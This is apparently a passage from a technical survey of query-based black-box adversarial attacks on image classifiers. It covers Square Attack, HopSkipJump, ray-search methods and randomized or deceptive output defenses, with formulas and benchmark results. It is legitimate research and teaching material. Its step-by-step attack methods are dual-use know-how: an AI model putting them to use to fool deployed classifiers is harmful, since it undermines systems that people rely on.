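Bandits does better on Inception-v3 here than in its original experiment because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed an error in how the Bandits code selected test images. The same fix lowers its failure rate on VGG-16 under an ℓ2 budget from 17.2% to 10.2%, so the error may partly explain why Bandits appeared to do worse than NES on that network.

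The median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that at least half of the successful attacks ended with the striped picture, before the search began. Convolutional networks are very sensitive to such stripes, so these query counts partly reflect a good first guess.

A change of 0.05 per number is visible. When the limit was lowered to 4/255, which is too small to see, Square Attack still succeeded on 99.7% of pictures for ResNet-50, but the mean number of queries rose from 73 to 652 and the median from 11 to 213. The formula N ≥ d(r/B)² from the linear example predicts about a tenfold increase when the budget shrinks by a factor of 3.2, as it did here. The mean rose ninefold on ResNet-50, fivefold on Inception-v3 and fourteenfold on VGG-16, which is fairly close given that the formula is for a different norm and a different kind of attack.

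Targeted attacks took more queries. With the limit back at 0.05, Square Attack reached a randomly chosen label on Inception-v3 every time, with a median of 2,859 queries, about a quarter of the NES attack's median. But under an ℓ2 limit, where a larger change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others, its targeted attacks failed on 33.5% of pictures, compared with about 25% for both Bandits and SimBA.

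### What the squares contribute

A search draws its next candidate from its proposal distribution. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested how much their choice of distribution mattered by replacing parts of it and repeating the attack on ResNet-50. All the versions below succeeded on every picture.

| Pixels changed together | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Independent for each pixel | Random | 393 | 132 |
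| Scattered at random | Independent for each pixel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | One color | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent for each pixel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One color | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One color | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

With the same striped start, unstructured changes took a mean of 401 queries and colored squares took 73, so the choice of proposal reduced the mean by a factor of more than five. The unstructured version in the first row assumes nothing about which pixels belong together, yet it still needed fewer queries on average than Bandits, which relies on neighboring pixels having similar slopes. Trying changes at the full budget and keeping the ones that help is therefore an effective search even without structured proposals.

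One explanation for the advantage of colored squares is that a convolutional network's first layer applies small filters to patches of neighboring pixels, and a square contains more complete patches than any other shape of the same area. If an attacker may change 36 pixels, a 6-by-6 square contains 16 patches of 3 by 3, a 3-by-12 rectangle contains 10, and a 2-by-18 strip contains none. But the exact shape makes only a modest difference compared with keeping the pixels together, since rectangles of random proportions needed 93 queries.

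The other explanation is that the effects of neighboring pixels tend to add up when the pixels move in the same direction. Suppose all 2,500 pixels of a 50-by-50 square have the same slope in the red channel. Moving them all in the same direction changes the score by 2,500 times the effect of one pixel. If each pixel moves up or down independently, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically only √2,500 = 50 times the effect of one pixel, so using one color changes the score 50 times as much. Real slopes vary within a square, which makes the gain smaller, but neighboring slopes are similar enough for one color to halve the number of queries.

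The attack also worked on three networks with dilated filters, which skip pixels instead of reading adjacent ones. It never failed, and it averaged 48 to 86 queries, depending on the network. This suggests that the similarity of neighboring slopes matters more than the fit between squares and filters.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search on a smooth function eventually reaches points where the gradient is as small as desired, provided the proposals overlap to some degree with every possible direction. Squares with independent signs meet this condition, but the more efficient squares of one color do not. If the slopes of a linear classifier alternated like a checkerboard, a one-color square with an even side would leave the score unchanged wherever the attacker put it. One-color squares work well because real classifiers rarely have slopes like that.

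### Where random search beats gradient attacks

Square Attack also did well on models that had undergone adversarial training, in which a model learns to correctly label pictures that are attacked during training. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, many researchers had tried to lower the robust accuracy of two such models, mostly with white-box attacks and with no limit on computation. For a model by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, the best earlier attack had left 88.13%, and Square Attack left 88.25%. For a second model, TRADES, the best earlier attack had left 93.33%, and Square Attack lowered this to 92.58%. Square Attack used up to a million queries on each picture, in 50 runs of 20,000.

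The gap was much larger when Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the Madry model, which was trained to resist only ℓ∞ changes, under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5. A standard white-box attack left robust accuracy at 69.2% with one starting point and 36.0% with a hundred. A single run of Square Attack, with 10,000 queries, left it at 2.4%.

A gradient describes only how the score responds to tiny changes in the input, so it can be close to zero or point the wrong way even when an adversarial input lies well within the perturbation budget. Square Attack compares the scores of images that differ by large steps instead of using gradients, so such gradients cannot mislead it.

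Attacks that estimate the gradient from small finite differences don't have this protection. Researchers therefore use Square Attack to check white-box results. AutoAttack, a standard robustness test, combines three white-box attacks with Square Attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that a defense that only obscures the gradient is then unlikely to inflate the result.

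### Robust models of large pictures

On larger pictures, adversarial training gives much better protection against random search. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, attacked hardened ImageNet classifiers, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255 and allowing Square Attack 1,000 queries per picture. The table shows how often each attack changed the label.

| Target | AutoAttack | Square Attack alone |
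|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% |

The last two are much larger networks, and their training also included extensive pretraining and data augmentation. On these, Square Attack found an adversarial input for about a third as many pictures as AutoAttack did. On an ordinary ResNet-50 with the same perturbation budget, half of Square Attack's successful attacks took at most 213 queries.

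Some of this gap arises because AutoAttack limits Square Attack to 5,000 queries. But the linear example suggests that a large gap would remain without that limit. Adversarial training increases r, the distance to the decision boundary. If r is 90% of the perturbation budget, a white-box attack still succeeds, but an attacker probing random directions in a 224-by-224 picture needs about 122,000 probes. With 1,000 probes, the same attacker can reach the boundary only if r is below about 8% of the budget. Square Attack's proposals are better than random directions, so its limits are less strict, but it should also fail first on pictures where a white-box attack barely succeeds.

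Picture size also helps explain why the MNIST results were so different. An MNIST picture has only 784 numbers, so a run of 20,000 queries allows about 25 per number. The ImageNet test allowed one query for every 150 numbers. Withholding the gradient therefore gives an ordinary classifier very little protection, but it gives considerably more to an already hardened classifier with high-dimensional inputs.

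### Learning what to propose

Both SimBA and Square Attack owe much of their efficiency to a person who knew what kind of change tends to fool image classifiers. Attackers can also learn this from data. (A policy in reinforcement learning is itself a learned proposal distribution, which a later section discusses.)

*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) reports an experiment running SimBA with perpendicular directions derived from the gradients of substitute models. These directions easily beat single pixels but did not generally beat hand-picked low-frequency waves.

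Learning helped Square Attack more. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) replaced the attack's fixed schedule with two small neural networks that choose the size and color of the next square. The size network's inputs include the number of queries made so far and the recent success rate of proposals, so it can adapt the squares to each image. They trained both networks on a single CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradients they could compute, then used them to attack other models with only the scores. Robust accuracy was up to 5.6% lower than with the fixed schedules on other CIFAR-10 models, and up to 20% lower on two datasets not used in training.

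Other attacks take their proposals from substitute models. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, Square Attack was the best random-search method, but the best score-based attack overall was MCG, which uses substitute models to learn what changes are likely to work and then refines them with queries. Substitutes help only if they resemble the target. Djilani and colleagues tested BASES, an attack that uses the target's scores to adjust the weight of each substitute. With ordinary substitutes, it changed the label on 81% of pictures for an ordinary ResNet-50, but on only 1.3% for the hardened Swin-L. Adding hardened substitutes raised its success rate on Swin-L to 12.6%, higher than Square Attack's.

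A recent attack uses general-purpose generative models to make its proposals and needs no training for the task. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, have a language model write three instructions for editing a picture, one each for the background, the weather, and the materials or colors. An image editor applies each instruction, and the attack queries the classifier with the result. The attack then combines the best instruction with the others, one at a time, and keeps each combination that raises the score. In the next round, it tells the language model which instructions scored well and which scored badly. If the label changes, the language model checks that the picture still shows the same object and looks plausible.

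With a limit of 100 queries per picture, this attack succeeded on 94.1% of pictures for ResNet-50. Successful attacks took 9.1 queries on average, or about two rounds of proposals. On Swin-B, the attack succeeded on 89.3% of pictures, compared with 23.8% for MCG under the same limit. It also succeeded on 97.7% for an adversarially trained Inception-v3, whose training covered faint noise but not fog or a new background.

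These figures aren't comparable with Square Attack's because the edits can change a pixel by any amount. The figures also depend on the language model, which both writes the instructions and judges whether the object is still present after the edit. Song and colleagues did guard against one loophole by counting an attack as failed if the classifier's new label was something the instruction had named.

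When instructions that had worked against Swin-B were reused on new pictures of the same kinds of object, ResNet-50 misclassified 49.5% of the edited pictures without any further search. It misclassified 33.4% when the instructions came from a simplified version of the attack, without the three categories, the feedback between rounds or the combining step. Much of this attack's strength therefore comes from proposing edits that many classifiers handle badly, before it queries the one under attack.

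## Attacks that see only the predicted label

The attacks described so far learn something even from a candidate that fails, because its score shows whether it came closer to succeeding than the last one. Many services return only a label, so the attacker sees just the sign of S:

φ(x) = +1 if S(x) > 0, and −1 otherwise.

This function is flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it jumps. A finite difference around the original picture is therefore zero in every direction.

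Near the boundary, the label depends on the direction of the step. In the linear example, a random step of length δ typically moves the picture only δ/√d toward or away from the boundary, which is δ/388 for a 224-by-224 picture. If the picture lies exactly on the boundary, half of all random steps lead to each side. If it lies one typical move away, 16% of steps cross the boundary, and if it lies three away, about 0.1% do. The attacker therefore has to find the boundary before it can learn anything about slopes from labels. It usually starts from a picture that the classifier already mislabels, because the label must change somewhere on the straight line from that picture to the original.

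### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective attack of this kind on large photographs. The untargeted version draws every pixel value at random until the classifier gives the resulting noise a label different from the original's. The targeted version starts from a photograph that the classifier already assigns to the target label. The starting picture looks nothing like the original, so the attack has to bring it closer while keeping the label wrong.

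Each round begins with a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original input unchanged. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a small step toward the original and keeps it if the label stays wrong. When the sideways steps are short enough for the boundary to look flat, about half of them should stay on the mislabeled side. The attacker shortens the steps if far fewer do and lengthens them if half or more do. The attack has converged when the step toward the original is close to zero.

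On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack's median squared distance from the original image was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack and about a third larger than that of DeepFool, both strong white-box attacks. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore get about as close to the original as one who uses gradients, but the Boundary Attack took 1.2 million queries per image to converge, while DeepFool took 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes.

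An attacker who only needs a change that people will overlook can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a dalmatian and moved it toward one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people would see only a cat, but the classifier still labeled the image "dalmatian". The attack also worked on Clarifai's commercial models for recognizing brands and celebrities, using only the name the service returned, though most of these pictures needed larger changes.

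### HopSkipJump

When a sideways step fails, the Boundary Attack discards it. But a failed step also carries information, because it shows a direction that leads back across the boundary. HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues developed, uses the failures as well:

1. The attacker takes a mislabeled picture and looks for the boundary on the line between it and the original. Each query tests the midpoint of the remaining stretch and so halves it. For a 224-by-224 picture, this binary search takes about 26 queries. It ends at a point x_t just on the mislabeled side.
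2. From x_t, the attacker tries B short steps in random directions u₁, …, u_B and queries the classifier after each one. The first round uses 100 directions, and round t uses 100√t.
3. The attacker averages the directions, counting a direction as +1 if the label stays wrong and as −1 if the original label comes back. The result is an estimate of the gradient's direction.
4. The attacker moves x_t along this estimate, away from the boundary and further into the mislabeled region. The first step tried is the distance to the original divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the label is wrong.
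5. The attacker returns to step 1 with the new picture.

With this schedule, 1,000 queries pay for about five rounds on a 224-by-224 picture, and 20,000 pay for about forty.

The estimate in step 3 is

ĝ = (1/B) Σ φ(x_t + δu_b) u_b,

where δ is the length of the short steps. A direction that raises S enters the sum as it is. One that lowers S enters with its sign reversed, so it then points toward higher S too. The directions add up along the gradient and mostly cancel otherwise. The sum has the same form as the one for random search on a linear classifier, so its cosine with the true gradient is again about 0.8√(B/d). Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, prove the exact version. For q random perpendicular directions, the squared cosine averages

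[(2/π)(q − 1) + 1] / d,

compared with q/d if the attacker could measure every slope exactly. At the boundary, labels therefore cost the attacker the same 57% in extra directions as random search does.

Combining the labels is essential. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an attacker who instead guesses whole directions at random, and its bound on the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, a normal approximation gives about 46 million guesses for an even chance of finding one direction with a cosine of 0.1. Averaging 48 labels at the boundary gives an estimate with the same cosine.

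The binary search never ends exactly on the boundary, so more than half of the short steps usually keep the wrong label. In the linear example, the search ends close enough that at least 16% of them cross back. If exactly 16% do, the average label φ̄ is 0.68, and the estimate contains 0.68 times the plain average of the random directions, which is pure noise. HopSkipJump removes this part by subtracting the average:

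ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) Σ [φ(x_t + δu_b) − φ̄] u_b.

In this example, the subtraction reduces the noise variance by nearly half. The paired samples in the NES attack serve the same purpose, as does the baseline in reinforcement learning, which a later section explains.

The next table gives the median ℓ2 distance from the original that each attack had reached on 100 ImageNet pictures for ResNet-50.

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
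|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Any wrong label | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump | Any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | A chosen label | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump | A chosen label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 9.75 is a typical change of about six brightness steps per pixel value, and 0.84 is about half a step. The ℓ∞ version of HopSkipJump moves each pixel value up or down according to the sign of its estimated slope. On CIFAR-10, after 1,000 queries, it found adversarial versions of around 70% of pictures with every pixel value within 8/255 of the original. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well.

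Defenses that hide the gradient do little against attacks that don't use it. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a second network on the first network's probabilities in a way that leaves many gradients close to zero. Against a distilled network for MNIST digits, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of pictures with 1,000 queries when it could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. Adversarial training protected the classifier much better. With the same limit and 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of pictures, though this was still more than the 7.4% for a standard white-box attack.

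### Starting points and the cost of a chosen label

After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance from the original image was 13 times as large when the attacker had to reach a chosen label as when any wrong label counted. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the nearest image with the chosen label can't be closer than the nearest image with any wrong label, and it is usually much farther away.

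The gap between targeted and untargeted distances grows with the number of labels. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 labels, the targeted distance for a ResNet after 20,000 queries was 1.6 times the untargeted one (0.21 versus 0.13). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels and images of the same size, the ratio was almost 5 (0.29 versus 0.06). ImageNet has 1,000 labels, but its images are also larger, so its ratio of 13 doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

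The targeted attack also starts farther away. For an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues blend the original with just enough random noise to change the label. For a targeted attack, they have to start from an unrelated photograph with the chosen label, and the attack uses part of its query budget to remove that photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and a smooth boundary, their procedure converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest mislabeled picture satisfies this condition, but so can points much farther away, and Chen and colleagues suggest that their targeted attack sometimes gets stuck at one.

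An attacker who has no photograph with the chosen label would struggle to find that label at all. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a straight path leads to it in *GuidedRay*. They changed every pixel value in a picture by the same amount, up where a second photograph was brighter and down where it was darker, and tried 200 sizes of change along each path. On ImageNet, 10.1% of these paths reached the chosen label when the second photograph had that label, and 0.5% did when it had some other label. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 38.7% and 21.5%.

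An untargeted attack can sometimes skip the starting point. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, search only among pictures already within the perturbation budget. They choose a pattern on a coarse grid of at most 18 by 18 pixels, enlarge it and add it to the picture. They then use a statistical model of the results to choose the next pattern, avoiding those that resemble earlier failures. With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value and at most 1,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 67% of pictures against ResNet-50, and successful attacks took 46 queries on average.

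Until the first success, every query returns the same answer, so the attack's model can do little more than spread the queries out. The attack succeeds because coarse patterns at the full perturbation budget often fool ordinary classifiers, as do the stripes that Square Attack starts with. When Shukla and colleagues limited the ℓ2 distance to 5, a much smaller change, the success rate on ResNet-50 fell to 20%.

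### Turning the label into a distance

Ray search gives the attacker a number to optimize even though the classifier returns only labels. The attacker draws a straight line, or ray, from the original picture x in a direction v and measures how far along it the label changes:

g(v) = the smallest r > 0 for which the classifier mislabels x + r·v.

If the boundary is smooth, turning the ray slightly usually changes this distance slightly. The attacker can therefore estimate the distance's gradient with the finite differences that score-based attacks use, and follow it to reduce the distance. Minhao Cheng and colleagues introduced this method in 2019 as the OPT attack. Its weakness is that measuring each distance requires a binary search, which takes about 10 queries for an accuracy of 0.001. In the HopSkipJump experiment on ResNet-50, OPT reached a median untargeted distance of 5.26 after 20,000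 queries, worse than either of the other attacks.

*Sign-OPT* (2019) avoids most of these searches. Once the attacker knows g(v), a single query can show whether a slightly different direction is better. The attacker queries the picture at distance g(v) along the new direction. If the classifier mislabels it, the boundary is closer in that direction, and if not, it is farther away. The attacker repeats this for many random directions, typically 200, and adds them up, each with a plus or minus sign set by its query's result, as HopSkipJump does. Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks.

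*RayS* (Chen, 2020) searches for a direction in which the boundary is close, without estimating slopes. It tries only directions that change every number in the picture by the same amount, up or down. It starts by raising them all, then reverses the change in one half of the picture, then in the other half, then in each quarter and so on, keeping each reversal that brings the boundary closer. On several defenses that had reported record robustness, RayS left robust accuracy up to 28% lower than the most popular white-box attack did.

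RayS still runs a binary search for each promising direction. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBA* that the attacker only needs to know which of two directions is better, not the distance to the decision boundary along either. Their attack queries both directions at the same distance from the original picture. If the classifier mislabels only one of the resulting pictures, the attack keeps that direction. If it mislabels both, the attack tries a smaller distance, and if it mislabels neither, a larger one. When each picture has an even chance of being mislabeled, half of the attempts separate the two directions, so a comparison takes two attempts, or four queries, on average. In their experiments, comparisons averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 queries.

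The attacker could save more queries by starting in a better direction than "raise everything". Liu and colleagues choose the starting direction from the frequencies present in the original picture, which requires no queries. They also avoid dividing the picture into equal blocks, because if the slopes within a block have different signs, the gains and losses from reversing the whole block cancel.

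### Results from 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues add momentum to ray search by estimating each gradient at a point predicted from earlier moves. Their label-only version, ARS-OPT-S, draws its random directions on a 56-by-56-pixel grid. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the mean ℓ2 distance for two classifiers, the convolutional network Inception-v4 and the Swin Transformer.

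| Classifier | Goal | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | Any wrong label | 25.0 | 3.9 | not tested |
| Inception-v4 | A chosen label | 59.2 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Swin | Any wrong label | 23.0 | 4.0 | not tested |
| Swin | A chosen label | 34.8 | 8.3 | 3.8 |

On Swin, the targeted attack took about twice as many queries as the untargeted one to reach the same distance, a much smaller increase than in the HopSkipJump experiment. But the target label was always the next one in ImageNet's list, and neighbors in that list are often related, such as two breeds of dog, so a random target would probably have been harder. In the untargeted test on Inception-v4, the older attack QEBA, which also used no substitute model, did better than ARS-OPT-S at both budgets, reaching distances of 16.5 after 2,000 queries and 3.7 after 10,000.

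CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, was harder to attack with labels alone. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the typical change was below about eight brightness steps per pixel value. ARS-OPT, which lacks the coarse grid, succeeded on 16.2% of pictures after 2,000 queries and on 30.7% after 10,000. Adding gradients from two substitute models raised these rates to 48.7% and 78.8%, so most of the successes with gradients depended on information the labels did not supply.

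For targeted attacks with fewer than 1,000 queries, *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) proposes keeping the starting photograph's edges, which help the classifier recognize the target object, and blending its smoother areas toward the original image. Across four ImageNet classifiers, this method removed 60% of the distance between the two images in an average of 251 queries, while the next-fastest attack took 845. The change was still easy to see after 500 queries on ResNet-50, where the median distance was 46.8, or about 31 brightness steps per pixel value. Switching to another attack for the final stage reduced the median to 4.0 in 20,000 queries.

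Yuan and colleagues also focus on finding a good starting direction. Their attack, GuidedRay, derives varied directions from one or more photographs with the chosen label and tests them with one query each. It then uses the RayS search to refine the first direction that works. Within budgets of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay had a higher success rate than five other attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

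It is hard to say how far these attacks have advanced since HopSkipJump, because HopSkipJump often does much worse in later comparisons than in its own paper. Wang and colleagues report that, with 10,000 queries to ResNet-50, it came within 0.05 per number on only 12.7% of pictures. In the original paper, by Chen and colleagues, half the pictures were within 0.017 after 5,000 queries. Wang and colleagues used newer weights for the network, which may explain part of the difference.

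### From score to label

The experiments with Square Attack and ADBA give a rough estimate of how much harder an attack is when the attacker can't see the score. Both attacks were untargeted and could change each input number by at most 0.05, using at most 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries. The ADBA figures are for its best version.

| Classifier | Square Attack, using scores | ADBA, using labels |
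|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100%, 73, 11 | 99.3%, 686, 273 |
| Inception-v3 | 99.7%, 197, 24 | 99.7%, 418, 149 |

Hiding the score from the attack barely affected its success rate. The mean number of queries roughly doubled on Inception-v3 and rose ninefold on ResNet-50, where the newer weights may again account for some of the increase. The medians rose more, by factors of about 6 and 25.

Comparing candidates by label explains only a small part of this. ADBA uses fewer than four queries to compare two candidates, and Square Attack uses two. A larger difference is that Square Attack stays within the perturbation budget from its first query, and its opening stripes often succeed immediately. ADBA starts with a change large enough to ruin the picture and has to reduce it to 0.05.

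Attacks need even more queries when they must produce a chosen label. Square Attack reached a random target label on Inception-v3 with a median of 2,859 queries. HopSkipJump's targeted test on ResNet-50 also used random target labels, but after 20,000 queries the median change was still 0.091 per number, almost twice the limit that Square Attack stayed within.

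## What noise in the feedback does to the search

Almost all the attacks described so far query a classifier that always returns the same output for the same picture. Rewards are often less consistent. A game may involve chance, and a language model grading an answer may accept it once and reject it the next time. Research on defenses shows how such variation affects a search, because many defenders deliberately corrupt their model's outputs. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) points out that query attacks assume each output corresponds exactly to the picture the attacker sent.

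### The price of averaging

In the panda example, where every slope has a size of 0.001, the two scores in each of the NES attack's pairs typically differ by Δ = 0.00078. Suppose each score also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of s = 0.01. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of s√2 = 0.014, about 18 times as large as Δ, so the better picture gets the better score only about 52% of the time.

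The attacker can query each picture k times and average the results, which reduces the noise in the difference to s√(2/k). It shrinks to the size of Δ when

k = 2s²/Δ²,

or about 330 repeats. A typical comparison is then right 84% of the time. But one gradient estimate, which took 50 queries without noise, now takes 16,500. Halving the noise again would take four times as many.

A larger probe counters the noise with fewer queries, although it averages the slope over a greater distance. If the attacker makes the random change to the picture ten times as large, Δ also grows about tenfold, and three or four repeats are enough.

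Repeating queries is not always sensible, because probing new directions also averages out noise. For the linear classifier, let ρ be the ratio of noise to signal in one probe. If the attacker makes N probes in total and repeats each direction k times, the squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about

N / [d(k + ρ²)].

When an attack estimates a gradient by averaging over random probes, it makes the most progress per query by scoring each probe once. Noise then multiplies the number of probes needed by 1 + ρ², where ρ is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to that of the true score differences between probes. Scoring each probe more than once only increases the total number of queries. Random search, by contrast, accepts or rejects each candidate outright, so one lucky score can set a false record that better candidates fail to beat.

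### Random noise on inputs and outputs

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add fresh Gaussian noise of strength ν to every image before it reaches the classifier. A linear classifier multiplies this noise and the attacker's probe by the same weights, so the noise's effect on the search depends only on the ratio of their sizes. With ν = 0.02, a simple finite-difference estimate needs about 800 times as many probes as it would without noise if the probe size is 0.001, and 9 times as many if it is 0.01.

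Experiments by Qin and colleagues also indicate that the ratio matters. On CIFAR-10, the NES attack almost never failed when the probe and the noise were both 0.01. On ImageNet, however, enlarging the probe from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. Their theory gives upper limits on the attacker's error, but a guarantee for the defender would need lower limits, as Fu, Guo and Luo point out in *Dashed Line Defense* (2026).

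The defender can also add noise to the output scores, or to the network's internal features, as in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Dashtbani and colleagues compared these defenses with their own, which randomly rescales the scores. The table gives attack success rates against ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures, with at most 10,000 queries and changes of up to 0.05 to each input value.

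| Defense | Accuracy lost, in points | NES | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 2.1 | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% | 52.2% |
| Output noise | 2.2 | 78.4% | 82.3% | 87.8% | 76.5% |
| Feature noise | 0.2 | 79.6% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 58.0% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% | 24.5% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 21.4% |

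The attackers above did not average repeated queries. When Qin and colleagues had attackers send each query 10 times and average the results, within a total of 10,000 queries, Square Attack's failure rate on ImageNet fell from 35.3% to 17.1%, while that of NES rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%. The linear example predicts this difference between random search (Square Attack) and gradient estimation (NES). On CIFAR-10, however, repeats helped NES a little, which the formula does not predict.

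### Random scaling and stalled searches

Random scaling multiplies the classifier's logits, the raw scores that it converts to probabilities, by a random positive number m. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does not change, but the odds between any two labels are raised to the power m. In the panda example, the odds of "panda" against "gibbon" are 3.5 to 1. They become 1.9 to 1 if m is 0.5, and about 276,000 to 1 if m is 10. Scaling also makes the confidence scores less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.5% with the widest range of m.

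A larger query budget barely helps against this defense. With the widest scaling range, Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.5% within 1,000 queries to 46.2% within 10,000, compared with a rise from 76.1% to 86.4% against weak input noise (ν = 0.01). False records are a likely reason for the stall. On ResNet-50, successful attacks against the widest scaling range took 14 queries on average, compared with 74 for the undefended model, so many probably succeeded with the opening stripes or the first few squares.

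Averaging revives the search. The next table shows Square Attack's success rate against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again with at most 10,000 queries per picture.

| Defense | No repeats | 25 repeats | 50 repeats | 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, ν = 0.01 | 89.8% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Output noise | 66.2% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Feature noise | 70.9% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |
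| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 59.9% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |

Repeating each query 100 times leaves enough budget for only about 100 candidates, so too much averaging can hurt the search. Still, the defense that had looked strongest lost much of its advantage once the attacker used averaging.

### Scores designed to mislead

Averaging cannot remove an error that is the same every time, so some defenders use a fixed rule to replace the true score with a misleading one. The rules below apply to the margin L, which is the original label's score minus the highest other score. An untargeted attacker wants to push L below zero.

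The first such defense, AAA, dates from 2022. Its linear version divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each. If τ is 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1, and a true margin of 1 appears as 5. A search for lower margins then moves away from the decision boundary. An attacker who realizes this can search for higher margins instead. A second version, AAA-sine, mixes rising and falling stretches to prevent this, but an attacker can reverse direction whenever progress stops. Dashtbani and colleagues found that this tactic raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%, and the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 2,946.

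Fu and colleagues designed their Dashed Line Defense to withstand such reversals. Within each interval, it alternates between two rules in narrow bands. With their settings, margins between 0 and 6 appear as either

1.8 + 0.7L or 1.8 − 0.3L.

Suppose the search reaches a true margin of 5 in a band that uses the second rule, and the reported margin is 0.3. A much better candidate, with a true margin of 1, is reported as 2.5 or 1.5, so the search rejects it. The search can then progress only if it finds a candidate good enough to leave the interval in one step.

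A standard search can provably get stuck this way even with unlimited queries. If no step changes the margin by more than 0.5, the original margin is at least 6, and each rule applies at random half the time, the chance of success is at most 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. Real attacks do better because their steps can be larger and many pictures start closer to the boundary. The table gives Square Attack's success rate on WideResNet-50 with at most 2,500 queries. The annealing attacker sometimes accepts a worse candidate, but does so less often as the attack continues.

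| Defense | Standard attacker | Reversing attacker | Annealing attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 94.1% | 41.9% |
| Input noise, ν = 0.02 | 46.7% | 44.3% | 43.8% |
| AAA-linear | 26.6% | 77.8% | 38.1% |
| AAA-sine | 47.6% | 63.2% | 44.1% |
| Dashed Line Defense | 27.7% | 28.1% | 39.1% |

The input-noise figures include the 4.2% of pictures that the classifier mislabeled without any attack. The other defenses did not reduce accuracy. Annealing works about equally well with and without a defense, so it seems to depend little on accurate scores. It also worked better than the other tested tactics against the Dashed Line Defense.

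For each query, the defense by Javeri and colleagues uses the classifier's own gradients to look for probabilities that would lead an attacker away from the true gradient, while keeping the top label and limiting the total change. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, this lowered Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%. It did not reduce accuracy, but it added about 15% to the computing time. The direction it exposed was, on average, only 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. In the linear example, a step in such a direction still makes about 90% as much progress as a step in the true direction, so the angle alone does not explain the drop in success rate.

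On ViT-B/16, the larger network, the plain attack succeeded against this defense on 33.8% of pictures, the reversing version on 30.1% and the averaging version on 24.0%. Both adaptations did worse than the attack they were meant to improve, so they are weak evidence of how well an attacker could do with a method designed for this defense.

### Attackers who ignore the scores

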